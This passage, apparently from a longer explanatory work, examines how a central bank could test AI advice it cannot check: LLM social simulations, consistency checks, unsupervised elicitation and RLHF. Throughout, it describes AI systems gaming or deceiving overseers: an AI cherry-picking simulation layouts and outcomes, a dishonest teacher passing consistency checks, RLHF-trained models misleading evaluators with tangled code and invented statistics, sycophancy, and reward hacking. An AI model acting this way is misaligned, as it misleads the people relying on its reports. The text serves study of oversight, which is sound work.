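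A review of 35 papers on simulations with language-model agents found that 15 relied only on subjective judgments, such as whether the agents seemed believable or the results resembled a familiar social pattern. In 22 papers, including those 15, such judgments were the only main method of evaluation. Some researchers asked a language model whether the agents seemed human. Most papers relied on a single run, and none adequately tested how the settings affected the results.

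Believability is weak evidence because language models write believable dialogue whether or not their agents choose as real people would. Comparing a simulation with real data helps only if the comparison covers the behaviour that matters. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of social media simulations. Researchers often build these to study a platform's algorithms but check them by comparing the style of the posts with real ones. The effect of an algorithm usually depends far more on when and how users react to one another than on how their posts are written.

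A simulation that reproduces a known pattern can also mislead. The language model may repeat historical events from its training text when the researchers wanted those events to emerge from the simulated interactions. This is much the same problem as look-ahead in a backtest. Larooij and Törnberg also describe a simulation of Reddit in which agents followed earlier likes and dislikes more strongly than people do. If simulated depositors copied one another too strongly, bank runs would look more likely than they are.

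Details that seem irrelevant can change how the agents behave. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The instructions always described a strategic player who wanted the highest payoff. Changing only the layout of the instructions, for example from prose to a table, moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points. The same change moved another model's rate by 1 point.

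An AI that builds the bank's simulation could try several layouts and keep the one that makes depositors panic at the right firms. It could also choose a layout without meaning to mislead and still produce that panic. Ye and colleagues argue that a claim from a simulation should be no stronger than its robustness tests support, and that policy advice needs the most thorough tests.

The AI can also choose which outcomes to report. It might report how many payments the rescue plan completes by Friday night and leave out the losses on the loans three months later, or a run on the two large banks that got no help. If it measured thirty outcomes and mentioned only the four that favoured its plan, the staff would be like an investor who sees only the best of many trading rules.

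### Before a simulation informs policy

Some researchers see these simulations as useful for decisions that nobody can rehearse in reality. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, give the example of a simulated crowd at a large event, which could expose flaws in an evacuation plan before an emergency. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUBENCH*, point out that no public environment exists for testing AI agents that triage emergency patients or respond to nuclear reactor alerts. Larooij and Törnberg also see some promise, because language models might capture how people respond to stories and institutions, which simple rules leave out.

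Luo and colleagues still want strict preconditions before a simulation influences policy. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the policy a government didn't choose, so the usual measures of predictive accuracy don't work. Accuracy can also be dangerous, since a good model of how immigrants respond to social support could help a hostile government plan deportations. They say policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings, simulate a population without its participation, or use a simulation without clear accountability. Accountability includes a record of who chose the scenarios and outcomes, independent validation, and a way for the people affected to contest the result.

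Participation has a practical benefit too, because people often notice when a model misdescribes them. In the payment example, a clearing firm's operations staff might have said at once that rivals would take over most of its payments. Luo and colleagues also warn that a provisional result can gain authority once it is in the official record, and later modellers may then calibrate their models against it.

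The bank needs a more accurate simulation when nobody can check its findings another way. If a simulated crowd jams at an exit, a safety inspector can measure the real exit, so it hardly matters how lifelike the crowd was. But nobody can check in advance whether depositors will panic, so a plan that depends on their staying calm needs a simulation that correctly predicts how they will behave.

### How well the simulators work

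A simulator has to keep track of everything an action changes. *ENVSIMBENCH* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 400 single steps from 167 simulated software systems. For each step, the model received the current records, a command and the code that carries out the command. It had to predict the system's reply and the new state of the records, and the researchers ran the code to get the right answers. The models got the records right at least 99 percent of the time when a command changed nothing, but only 10 to 23 percent of the time when it changed something.

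The replies often gave no sign of the error. When they failed on steps with three or more changes, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50 to 64 percent of the time. In a payment simulation, the reply could confirm a transfer that never left the sender's account, and a clearing firm might survive because its money never ran out. The test was strict, since one wrong field counted as a failure and some fields, such as clock times, were impossible to predict. The models also answered without extended reasoning. The bank can avoid much of this weakness by having a language model write ordinary code for the simulator and letting that code do the bookkeeping.

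Hu and colleagues tested whether the choice of simulator changes which AI agents look best. They gave eight agents the same workplace tasks in three versions, each with a different language model simulating the workplace software. In 24 of 28 pairs of agents, the same agent did better with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator as with Qwen 3.5 Plus. The average score was 68 percent with Gemini, 63 percent with Qwen, and 29 percent with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents but a poor simulator. It invented two empty hospital rooms, left a specialist off a staff list, and refused a customer's return under a rule that was not in the specification.

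The agreement between Gemini and Qwen supports the rankings, though both could be wrong in the same way. Many of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen team and had an interest in Qwen doing well, but Qwen ranked lower as an agent in its own simulator than in Gemini's. The tasks came from a process that used Gemini as the simulator, which may also have put the other two at a disadvantage.

An expert who knows that a simulator is faulty still has to decide whether the fault matters. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, tested this with a simulator that predicts how quickly a group of computers will answer requests under four competing designs. They planted one error at a time, such as giving each data transfer its own link when the real system shares one. They found pairs of workloads for which the faulty simulator recommended the same design, but the error made that recommendation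 wrong for only one workload in each pair. A model that accepted every recommendation would therefore score 50 percent.

Of 13 models, GPT-6 Astra scored 95 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol 86 percent, while the rest scored between 49 and 67 percent. When models identified the error, they still chose the wrong design about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the error in 112 of 174 answers, and in 166 when told to inspect the simulator's code. But it also rejected more good recommendations, and its accuracy rose only from 63 to 68 percent.

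An AI reviewer's approval is therefore much stronger evidence from some models than from others. Over three attempts at each problem, GPT-6 Astra kept 80 of 87 valid recommendations and none of the 87 invalid ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the extra instruction, kept 76 valid ones and about 52 invalid ones, so it was only about 1.5 times as likely to approve a valid recommendation as an invalid one. All the models had an accurate description of the system to compare with the code. The bank can't supply such a description for depositors in a new kind of crisis, and even the best reviewer might do much worse without it.

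In the physical sciences, a checker can use laws that any correct answer must obey. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent turns a problem into a precise specification, another writes and runs the simulation, and a third applies standard numerical checks. Before the run, the third agent checks that the units agree, the problem has a single stable solution, and the chosen method will converge on it. Afterwards, it looks for violations of physical laws, such as mass appearing from nowhere.

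Across 134 problems, the system without the checker gave plausible wrong answers with no warning in 56 cases, or 42 percent. The checks before the run reduced this to 8 cases, and the later checks to 2, or 1.5 percent. On 72 problems submitted by outside scientists, the success rate was 89 percent with the checker and 53 percent without it. Yang, the paper's only author, works for the company developing the system and declares this as a significant conflict of interest. An independent coordinator managed the test on the 72 problems, but the outside replication covered only the 12 problems used to develop the checks.

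Both remaining failures occurred where a small change in conditions can switch a system from one behaviour to another, as when a column is about to buckle. Financial systems may well behave similarly in a panic. The bank can apply some checks of this kind, because every payment must debit one account and credit another. These checks would catch the missing transfers described above, but no accounting rule determines how many payments customers could reroute.

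### Loopholes in simulated rules

A model trained inside a simulation may learn to exploit the rules being simulated or the simulator itself, and either can produce a high score. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations, with later amendments removed. They planted loopholes in another 20, then made the last 20 by rewriting those as rules of invented worlds. In each system, they trained a language model by rewarding it for plans that scored well. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulated the results by translating each plan into actions, working out the consequences and awarding points. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule to close it.

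On the real regulations, the trained model found 61 percent of the gaps that later amendments closed, without being told to look for loopholes, and 91 percent of its strategies matched an amendment. One plan for cheap air travel was to book a longer journey and get off at the stopover, taking only hand luggage and leaving out the frequent-flyer number. This plan matched nine of the ten amendments to the airline's rules. When asked to review its own strategies, the model flagged only 37 percent as exploitative, so asking an AI teacher to criticise its own plan would offer little protection.

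The model may have recalled some of these loopholes rather than discovered them, because the real ones are public. Without the training, it found 54 percent of the real loopholes in the same number of attempts. In the invented worlds, it did worse with training (52 percent) than without it (61 percent).

Liu and colleagues ran two checks on whether the loopholes were artefacts of the simulator. Human annotators compared a sample of plans with the actions Gemini had recorded for them, and accepted Gemini's reading in 115 of 128 judgments. The researchers also showed the model 441 pairs of plans, in both orders, and asked which plan the simulator would score higher. Its accuracy was 53.7 percent, close to chance, and it tended to choose whichever plan came first. The researchers took this as evidence that the model had not simply learned what the simulator scored highly.

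That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because training can teach a model to produce plans that exploit a quirk without teaching it to recognise them. The controller that made fireballs vanish in the learned Doom game, for example, could not have described its trick. The matches with real amendments are better evidence, because those amendments closed gaps that existed outside the simulator. Gemini also decided which strategies matched, but it agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. The evidence is weakest for the 13 percent of distinct strategies that matched no amendment. Running those through a simulator built on a different model would have been a more direct test.

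Liu and colleagues suggest using the method to find gaps in new rules before they take effect, with human experts checking each gap. This seems sensible, since a lawyer can check whether the gap is there by reading the rule.

### Taking the test out of the teacher's hands

The bank can keep the AI as a teacher and have someone else build the test. Luo and colleagues propose that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, especially if they have an interest in the result. Economists at another institution could write the simulator from their own data without seeing the formula for hidden fragility, and the AI shouldn't see their code. In the loophole experiment, Liu and colleagues similarly hid the list of possible actions and their consequences from the model they were training. A different language model would be a better choice than the teacher to write the simulator,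 though it might share the teacher's assumptions.

Before the first run, the authors should write down their assumptions, the instructions for the simulated people, the number of runs and the outcomes that would count against the plan. Yang's test on outside problems followed this practice, and its rules for success were fixed more than three weeks before the first run. For any uncertain assumption, the authors should commit to a range of values. In the payment example, the clearing firm does more damage than the bank only if its customers could not reroute more than half of its payments. The staff can ask the firm's operations managers about this on Wednesday, but the managers have a reason to exaggerate because their firm stands to receive a loan.

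The bank can then test the simulator on cases with known answers. If a clearing firm once had an outage that never became public, the staff can check whether the simulator predicts how many payments customers rerouted, a number no language model could have read. They can also plant false measures and count how many pass. If they try 20 and none passes, the true pass rate for such measures could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If sound measures pass 90 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is then at least 6.4, so a pass would raise the staff's confidence in hidden fragility from 80 to about 96 percent. This holds only if the planted measures are as subtle as the ones an AI might propose. Some should rest on mistaken assumptions common among economists, because the simulator's developers may have made them too.

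## Forecasts and beliefs checked only for consistency

A central bank that has no outcomes to compare with an AI's answers, and doesn't trust its simulator, can still check whether the answers are consistent with one another. Probabilities obey fixed rules, so a set of forecasts that breaks those rules contains at least one error, whatever the outcome. The bank also gets the result of this check immediately.

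Suppose two advisers forecast which firms will fail by the end of the month. The table also gives the true chances, which nobody at the bank can see.

| Outcome | True chance | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only clearing firms fail | 10% | 15% | 80% |
| At least one large bank fails | 30% | 35% | 10% |
| No firm fails | 60% | 65% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 115% | 100% |

Exactly one of these outcomes will occur, so the forecasts should total 100 percent, but Adviser A's total 115. If A is willing to bet at these odds, a trader can sell A three tickets for €15, €35 and €65, each paying €100 if its outcome occurs. The trader collects €115 and pays out €100 on the winning ticket, so A loses €15 whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities allows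 no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution fits them all.

Nobody can make a Dutch book against Adviser B, yet B's forecasts are wrong by up to 70 percentage points, compared with up to 5 for A's. A bank that followed B's advice would rescue the clearing firms and neglect the large banks. By de Finetti's theorem, the forecasts that are safe from a Dutch book are exactly those that obey the laws of probability, so no further consistency test of the same answers could find anything wrong with B.

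Language models often make A's kind of mistake. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. In one particularly bad case, a model gave 40 percent to one range, 38.33 percent to the next, and 81.67 percent to the two combined. If bets at those odds each paid a dollar for a win, a trader could buy the first two, sell the third, and be sure of a 3.3 cent profit.

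### Checking a chess program against itself

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this approach for models more capable than their examiners. The examiner doesn't need to know the right answers, only how they must relate to one another. For instance, a team's chance of surviving the group stage of a World Cup can't be lower than its chance of winning the tournament.

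Their main test was on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays better than any human. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing about the game. Yet doing so changed Leela's rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6 percent of 200,000 constructed positions. The rating should also stay about the same after the move Leela recommends. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed checkmate. After the move, it put Black's chance at zero.

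Failures like these are rare, and a search that evolved awkward positions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Passing a few hundred random checks is weak evidence, then, that a model is consistent everywhere. A single violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but doesn't show which one.

These checks might have caught the tampered AlphaZero imagined earlier, which overrated one losing plan. Rotating the board would not expose the error if the program overrated the plan equally in every orientation. But following its recommended moves to the end of the game would, because the game ends in a loss and the rating has to fall along the way. The bank can't run this second check before Friday, because it has no chain of forecasts that reaches a known result by then.

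### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistency could be used as a proxy for accuracy. They gave language models groups of related questions and measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. They compared these measurements with the models' Brier scores, where a Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower Brier scores are better.

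The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score for six of the ten checks. A positive correlation means the more consistent models were also more accurate.

| Rule the forecasts should obey | Does always answering 50% pass? | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and not-P add up to 100% | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "P or Q" is at least as likely as either, and no likelier than their sum | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
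| "P and Q" is no likelier than either, and not too unlikely given both | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could pass three of their ten consistency checks by answering 50 percent to every question. By their definitions, such a forecaster would pass seven. On the news questions, the three checks it would fail are also the three that tracked accuracy best. One would expect this pattern if a check is useful only when such a forecaster fails it, but with so few models, it may be partly luck.

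Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship across 15 newer models, with a correlation of 0.91 between the consistency and accuracy rankings. But large differences in consistency corresponded to small differences in accuracy. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while their Brier scores only ranged from 0.197 to 0.216.

Consistency became a weaker sign of accuracy once someone optimised for it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked a model related questions, then adjusted its answers to remove the profit a trader could make from their inconsistencies. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. They warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to satisfy the measure without forecasting any better.

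Yuan, Alur and colleagues had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web, and generated related questions for each one. They then trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning. The table compares the smaller model with other methods on 1,587 test questions. The last column shows how far probabilities that should add up to 100 percent were from that total.

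| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest adjustment that obeys every rule | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Trained reviser | −9.3% | −86% |
| Reviser trained with no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Reviser given ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Reviser not given GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

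The first two methods made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but one improved accuracy and the other reduced it. The trained reviser did much better, though apparently not because of consistency. It was about as accurate without the penalty, or when it never saw a related question. It lost most of the gain when the reasoning was removed. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which training on real outcomes made forecasts more consistent, even though the training did not reward consistency. Improving accuracy seems to help consistency more than improving consistency helps accuracy.

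### Any feature can satisfy the condition

Some researchers hoped that consistency could reveal what a model knows even when it says something false. Burns and colleagues proposed a method called contrast-consistent search in 2022. It presents each yes-or-no question to a model twice, once with "yes" attached and once with "no", and trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations. The classifier gives the "yes" version a probability p⁺ of being true and the "no" version a probability p⁻. Training minimises this quantity, summed over the questions:

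loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the classifier from answering 50 percent to everything. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than knowledge to satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies them perfectly. The construction takes three steps:

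1. Choose any feature, such as whether the question has an odd number of letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h.
3. The first term is then (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0. One of the two probabilities is 0, so the second term is 0 as well.

The loss can't go any lower, so it gives no reason to prefer the truth to counting letters. A second theorem covers classifiers whose probabilities aren't all 0 or 1. Flipping both probabilities for a question, for example from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, reverses the classifier's answer but doesn't change a symmetrical version of the loss. A classifier with any chosen set of answers can therefore have the same loss as the original.

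The same holds if the bank's staff ask the AI whether each of 20 firms is fragile, and then whether each is safe. Any of the 1,048,576 possible lists of fragile firms, including a list of exactly the firms the governor dislikes, passes the consistency check if the second set of answers is the opposite of the first.

The theorems don't show that training will find any given feature, or that the classifier can represent every feature. In practice, training tends to find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Classifiers that had separated good reviews from bad ones then did no better than chance, and many instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice,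 the classifiers learned to predict her opinion.

### Learning without an answer key

Newer methods ask for more than opposite answers to opposite questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation, which searches for a set of true-or-false labels with a high score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

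Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can infer each label from all the others, and α sets its weight in the score. The search starts with eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and repairs any contradictions. It sometimes accepts a worse score early on to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then train the model on the labels it found.

| Task | Trained on the method's labels | Trained on reference labels |
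|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | 79.7% | 80.5% |

These results are impressive, especially on the third task, where people scored only 60 percent. Their labels were perfectly consistent, so they would have passed any consistency check. Wen and colleagues credit most of the method's success to mutual predictability, while the consistency rules mainly stop it from giving every example the same label.

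The method therefore depends on the model already having the right concept. To show this, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and used the method to pick the better poem in each pair. It did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) similarly proves that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produced the data well.

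This is a serious limitation for a newly taught concept. If the bank used the method to label fragile firms, the labels would reflect the model's most natural idea of fragility, which might be the same mistaken one that produced the formula. A real discovery might be as hard for the method to find as the preference for sunny poems.

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues looked for simpler ways to get the same benefit. One was to have a model label examples, show it those labels as a guide for the next round, and repeat. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that this method produces similarly accurate labels with far fewer resources.

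Canavan and colleagues then tested a range of label-free methods, and methods trained on easier tasks, under less favourable conditions. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When asked to sort public statements by factual accuracy, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. They were also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on maths. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people would use these methods where they have no known answers to check against. The study did not test models that deliberately interfere.

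Agreement is even riskier as a reward during training. In one common approach, a model answers the same question several times and earns a reward for giving the majority answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that worked out the right answers to two science problems but gave "0" as its final answer to both. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward pushes a model towards whichever answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong. In an experiment from *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose faster under this kind of reward than under training with correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. Majority votes can still be useful when the model is usually right, but according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled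 when training without labelled answers works.

### Hidden, numerous or costly checks

Suppose 90 percent of sound concepts pass a consistency check, because even honest models sometimes contradict themselves, while a dishonest teacher that can compute the check always passes. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and lowers the bank's confidence in the hidden fragility concept from 80 to 78 percent. A failure is still worth investigating because it proves that some answer is wrong, though the cause is more likely to be carelessness than deception.

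Consistency checks are harder to pass when the AI can't see the related questions together. When Andrews and Sarkar asked the model GPT-OSS-120B about 14 related events in separate sessions, a trader could use its answers to guarantee a profit averaging 0.2 percent of the total stake. When they asked about all 14 in one prompt, the profit nearly vanished. The bank's staff should therefore spread related questions across sessions with no shared memory. This would catch a teacher that makes up each answer as it goes along, but not one that works from a fixed formula such as hidden fragility. Adviser B could likewise answer every question from the same wrong table.

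Asking more questions has the same limit. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random, or having an adversary look for the ones a forecaster will fail. Both make it harder to prepare answers one by one, but a forecaster that answers from any complete probability distribution passes every check.

Checks that take a lot of computation help only if the teacher can't do that computation. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) discusses logical induction, a theory in which beliefs are rational if no trader with limited computing power can exploit them. In the bank's case, the staff probably have less computing power than the teacher. Even if they found a check too hard for the teacher, an honest teacher of the same ability would tend to fail it too, so the staff would learn little about honesty from the result.

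The staff can improve the check by including facts the teacher doesn't control. On Tuesday they could ask the teacher how likely a clearing firm is to delay payments on Wednesday, and how likely the firm is to fail on Friday with and without a delay. On Wednesday they would learn whether the firm had delayed payments, and the teacher would be committed to the matching Friday forecast. They could also compare its Wednesday forecast with what happened, which a consistency check alone doesn't do. But a teacher that was honest about Wednesday and lied only in its Friday forecasts would still pass.

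## Language models trained to win human approval

The central bank could also ask a panel of economists to read the AI's explanation of hidden fragility and vote on whether to trust it. The economists would bring knowledge of banking that comparing the AI's answers with one another would not. But developers train language models partly on people's approval, so the AI has had a lot of practice at passing this kind of test.

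The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. The developers want correct answers, but the raters can only reward answers that look correct to them.

### More approval without more accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how far human approval can diverge from correctness. Their models were small and far weaker than today's, and both tasks had known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In the programming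 task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from a model before or after RLHF.

The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train the programming model this way. In a pilot, the students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

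| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless.

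Suppose the students approved 80 percent of correct programs both before and after the training. The likelihood ratio of their approval would then have fallen from 2.7 to 1.7. If someone was 80 percent confident that a program was correct, the students' approval should have raised that confidence to 92 percent for the original model's program, but only to 87 percent for the trained model's.

Wen and colleagues also looked at how the trained models misled people. Some of their wrong programs passed all of a student's three to five tests. One of these passed only 27 percent of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent but got caught. The trained model also wrote tangled programs with fewer separate functions, so students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. In the reading task, the original model sometimes switched from defending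 one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics.

Human understanding is a useful test when it helps people find mistakes. In the tidier programs, a student who could see what each function was for could find the one with the mistake. Similarly, the bank's staff learn more from an explanation that breaks hidden fragility into parts they can check, such as the share of payments customers could not reroute, than from a fluent essay on why clearing firms matter, which they might understand perfectly and still have no way to check.

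The researchers then repeated the training with a better reward, which the models earned only for choosing the right answer or passing every test. Accuracy improved, and people approved wrong answers much less often than after the original training. Overall approval rose only slightly, and in some cases fell. On the reading task, the model got no reward for a persuasive explanation, and evaluators often said they weren't sure. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the trouble, and that reinforcement learning with a good one is much safer. The bank can't supply that reward for Friday's decision, because nobody knows the right answer.

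The programming result is a little less surprising than it looks, because a model rewarded for passing two simple tests will learn to pass simple tests. The researchers chose that reward because it resembled what the students did. The Chatbot Arena result is better evidence about ordinary training, since developers do use ratings of that kind. Three minutes is also a short time, and a panel with a week might do much better.

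### An update that users liked

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

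The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on whether users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company ran four kinds of checks before release:

- **Offline evaluations**, which score the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of those that could affect a launch tracked sycophancy.
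- **Safety evaluations** mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.
- **Expert testers** talked with the model at length. Some said it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.
- **A/B tests** gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

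OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' unease alone was enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update, citing the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

The user test was very unlikely to catch sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the model, and the thumbs-up reward had trained the model to be liked. A sycophantic update should pass such a test at least as often as a sound one, so a pass is not evidence that the update is sound (its likelihood ratio, sound to sycophantic, is 1 or less). The offline evaluations didn't measure sycophancy, so they provided little evidence about it. The testers' unease was probably the best evidence OpenAI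 had, but its value depends on how often testers feel the same unease about sound updates, which OpenAI doesn't report.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. For the bank, this means writing down the panel's vague objections and investigating them before Friday, even if the governor and most of the staff love the new measure. OpenAI could withdraw its update within days, which the bank can't do with its loans.

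### Errors that nobody intended

Human approval also guides the training of AI systems that do research. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which AI agents study whether the next, more capable model is safe. The agents and their human supervisors combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If the probability is high enough, the company deploys that model, which then helps assess its successor.

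The paper argues that the assessment could be disastrously wrong even if the agents don't sabotage the research. Much of the work requires judgments that have no clear standard of success and that people often get wrong, such as how much an experiment on a small, weak model reveals about a large, capable one. Human researchers make these mistakes too, but the paper gives several reasons to expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find.

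One reason is the training for approval described above. Suppose 100 papers each contain one serious error, and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training then teaches the agents to avoid 75 of those 80 errors but does nothing about the 20 that reviewers miss. Only 25 papers are now faulty, so the research is much better. But reviewers will miss the errors in 20 of those 25, or 80 percent, up from 20 percent before the training. A clean review therefore does less to distinguish a sound paper from a faulty one.

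Agents can also make mistakes no human colleague would make. The paper's example is an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Anyone could fix this in seconds, but a reviewer checking the statistics may never look at the file names.

The third concerns correlated errors. Agents built on the same model share training data and ways of reasoning, so they may all make the same mistake. Their human reviewers may also share a bias. Adding numbers to the earlier example of ten papers that rely on one unproven theory shows how much this can matter. Suppose that, if the theory is right, each paper independently concludes that a model is safe 90 percent of the time when it is safe and 30 percent of the time when it is unsafe. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance the theory is wrong, in which case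 every paper will conclude that any model is safe. The table shows the likelihood ratio when all the papers report that the model is safe.

| Papers, all favourable | Ratio if the theory is certainly right | Ratio with a 10% chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 81 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 4.1 |
| 100 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.0 |

Ten papers that seem to settle the matter provide little more evidence than one good paper, and a hundred unanimous papers provide none. Even for a safe model, about ten of the hundred should have been unfavourable by chance, so perfect agreement is a sign that the theory is wrong. The bank would face the same problem if it asked ten copies of one AI to review hidden fragility and all ten approved.

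Real dependencies are harder to see than this one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can share a weakness even when no two seem related. They add that a new ability in the next model could undermine many papers at once. An agent could pick out a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but people would have to trust its choice. Agents will probably also begin to invent the safety metrics that other agents try to improve, and a flaw in one metric would affect all the research that uses it.

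A published safety assessment already shows some of this difficulty. Anthropic assesses each new model partly by going through its safety argument for the previous one and noting what has changed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this as practical because the company releases models so often. But he fears that each small change will seem too minor to matter, and that Anthropic will keep relying on the argument after it has stopped being credible. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model's greater capabilities had weakened some of the claims supporting the argument but not its conclusions. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk is still low.

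### How often models cheat

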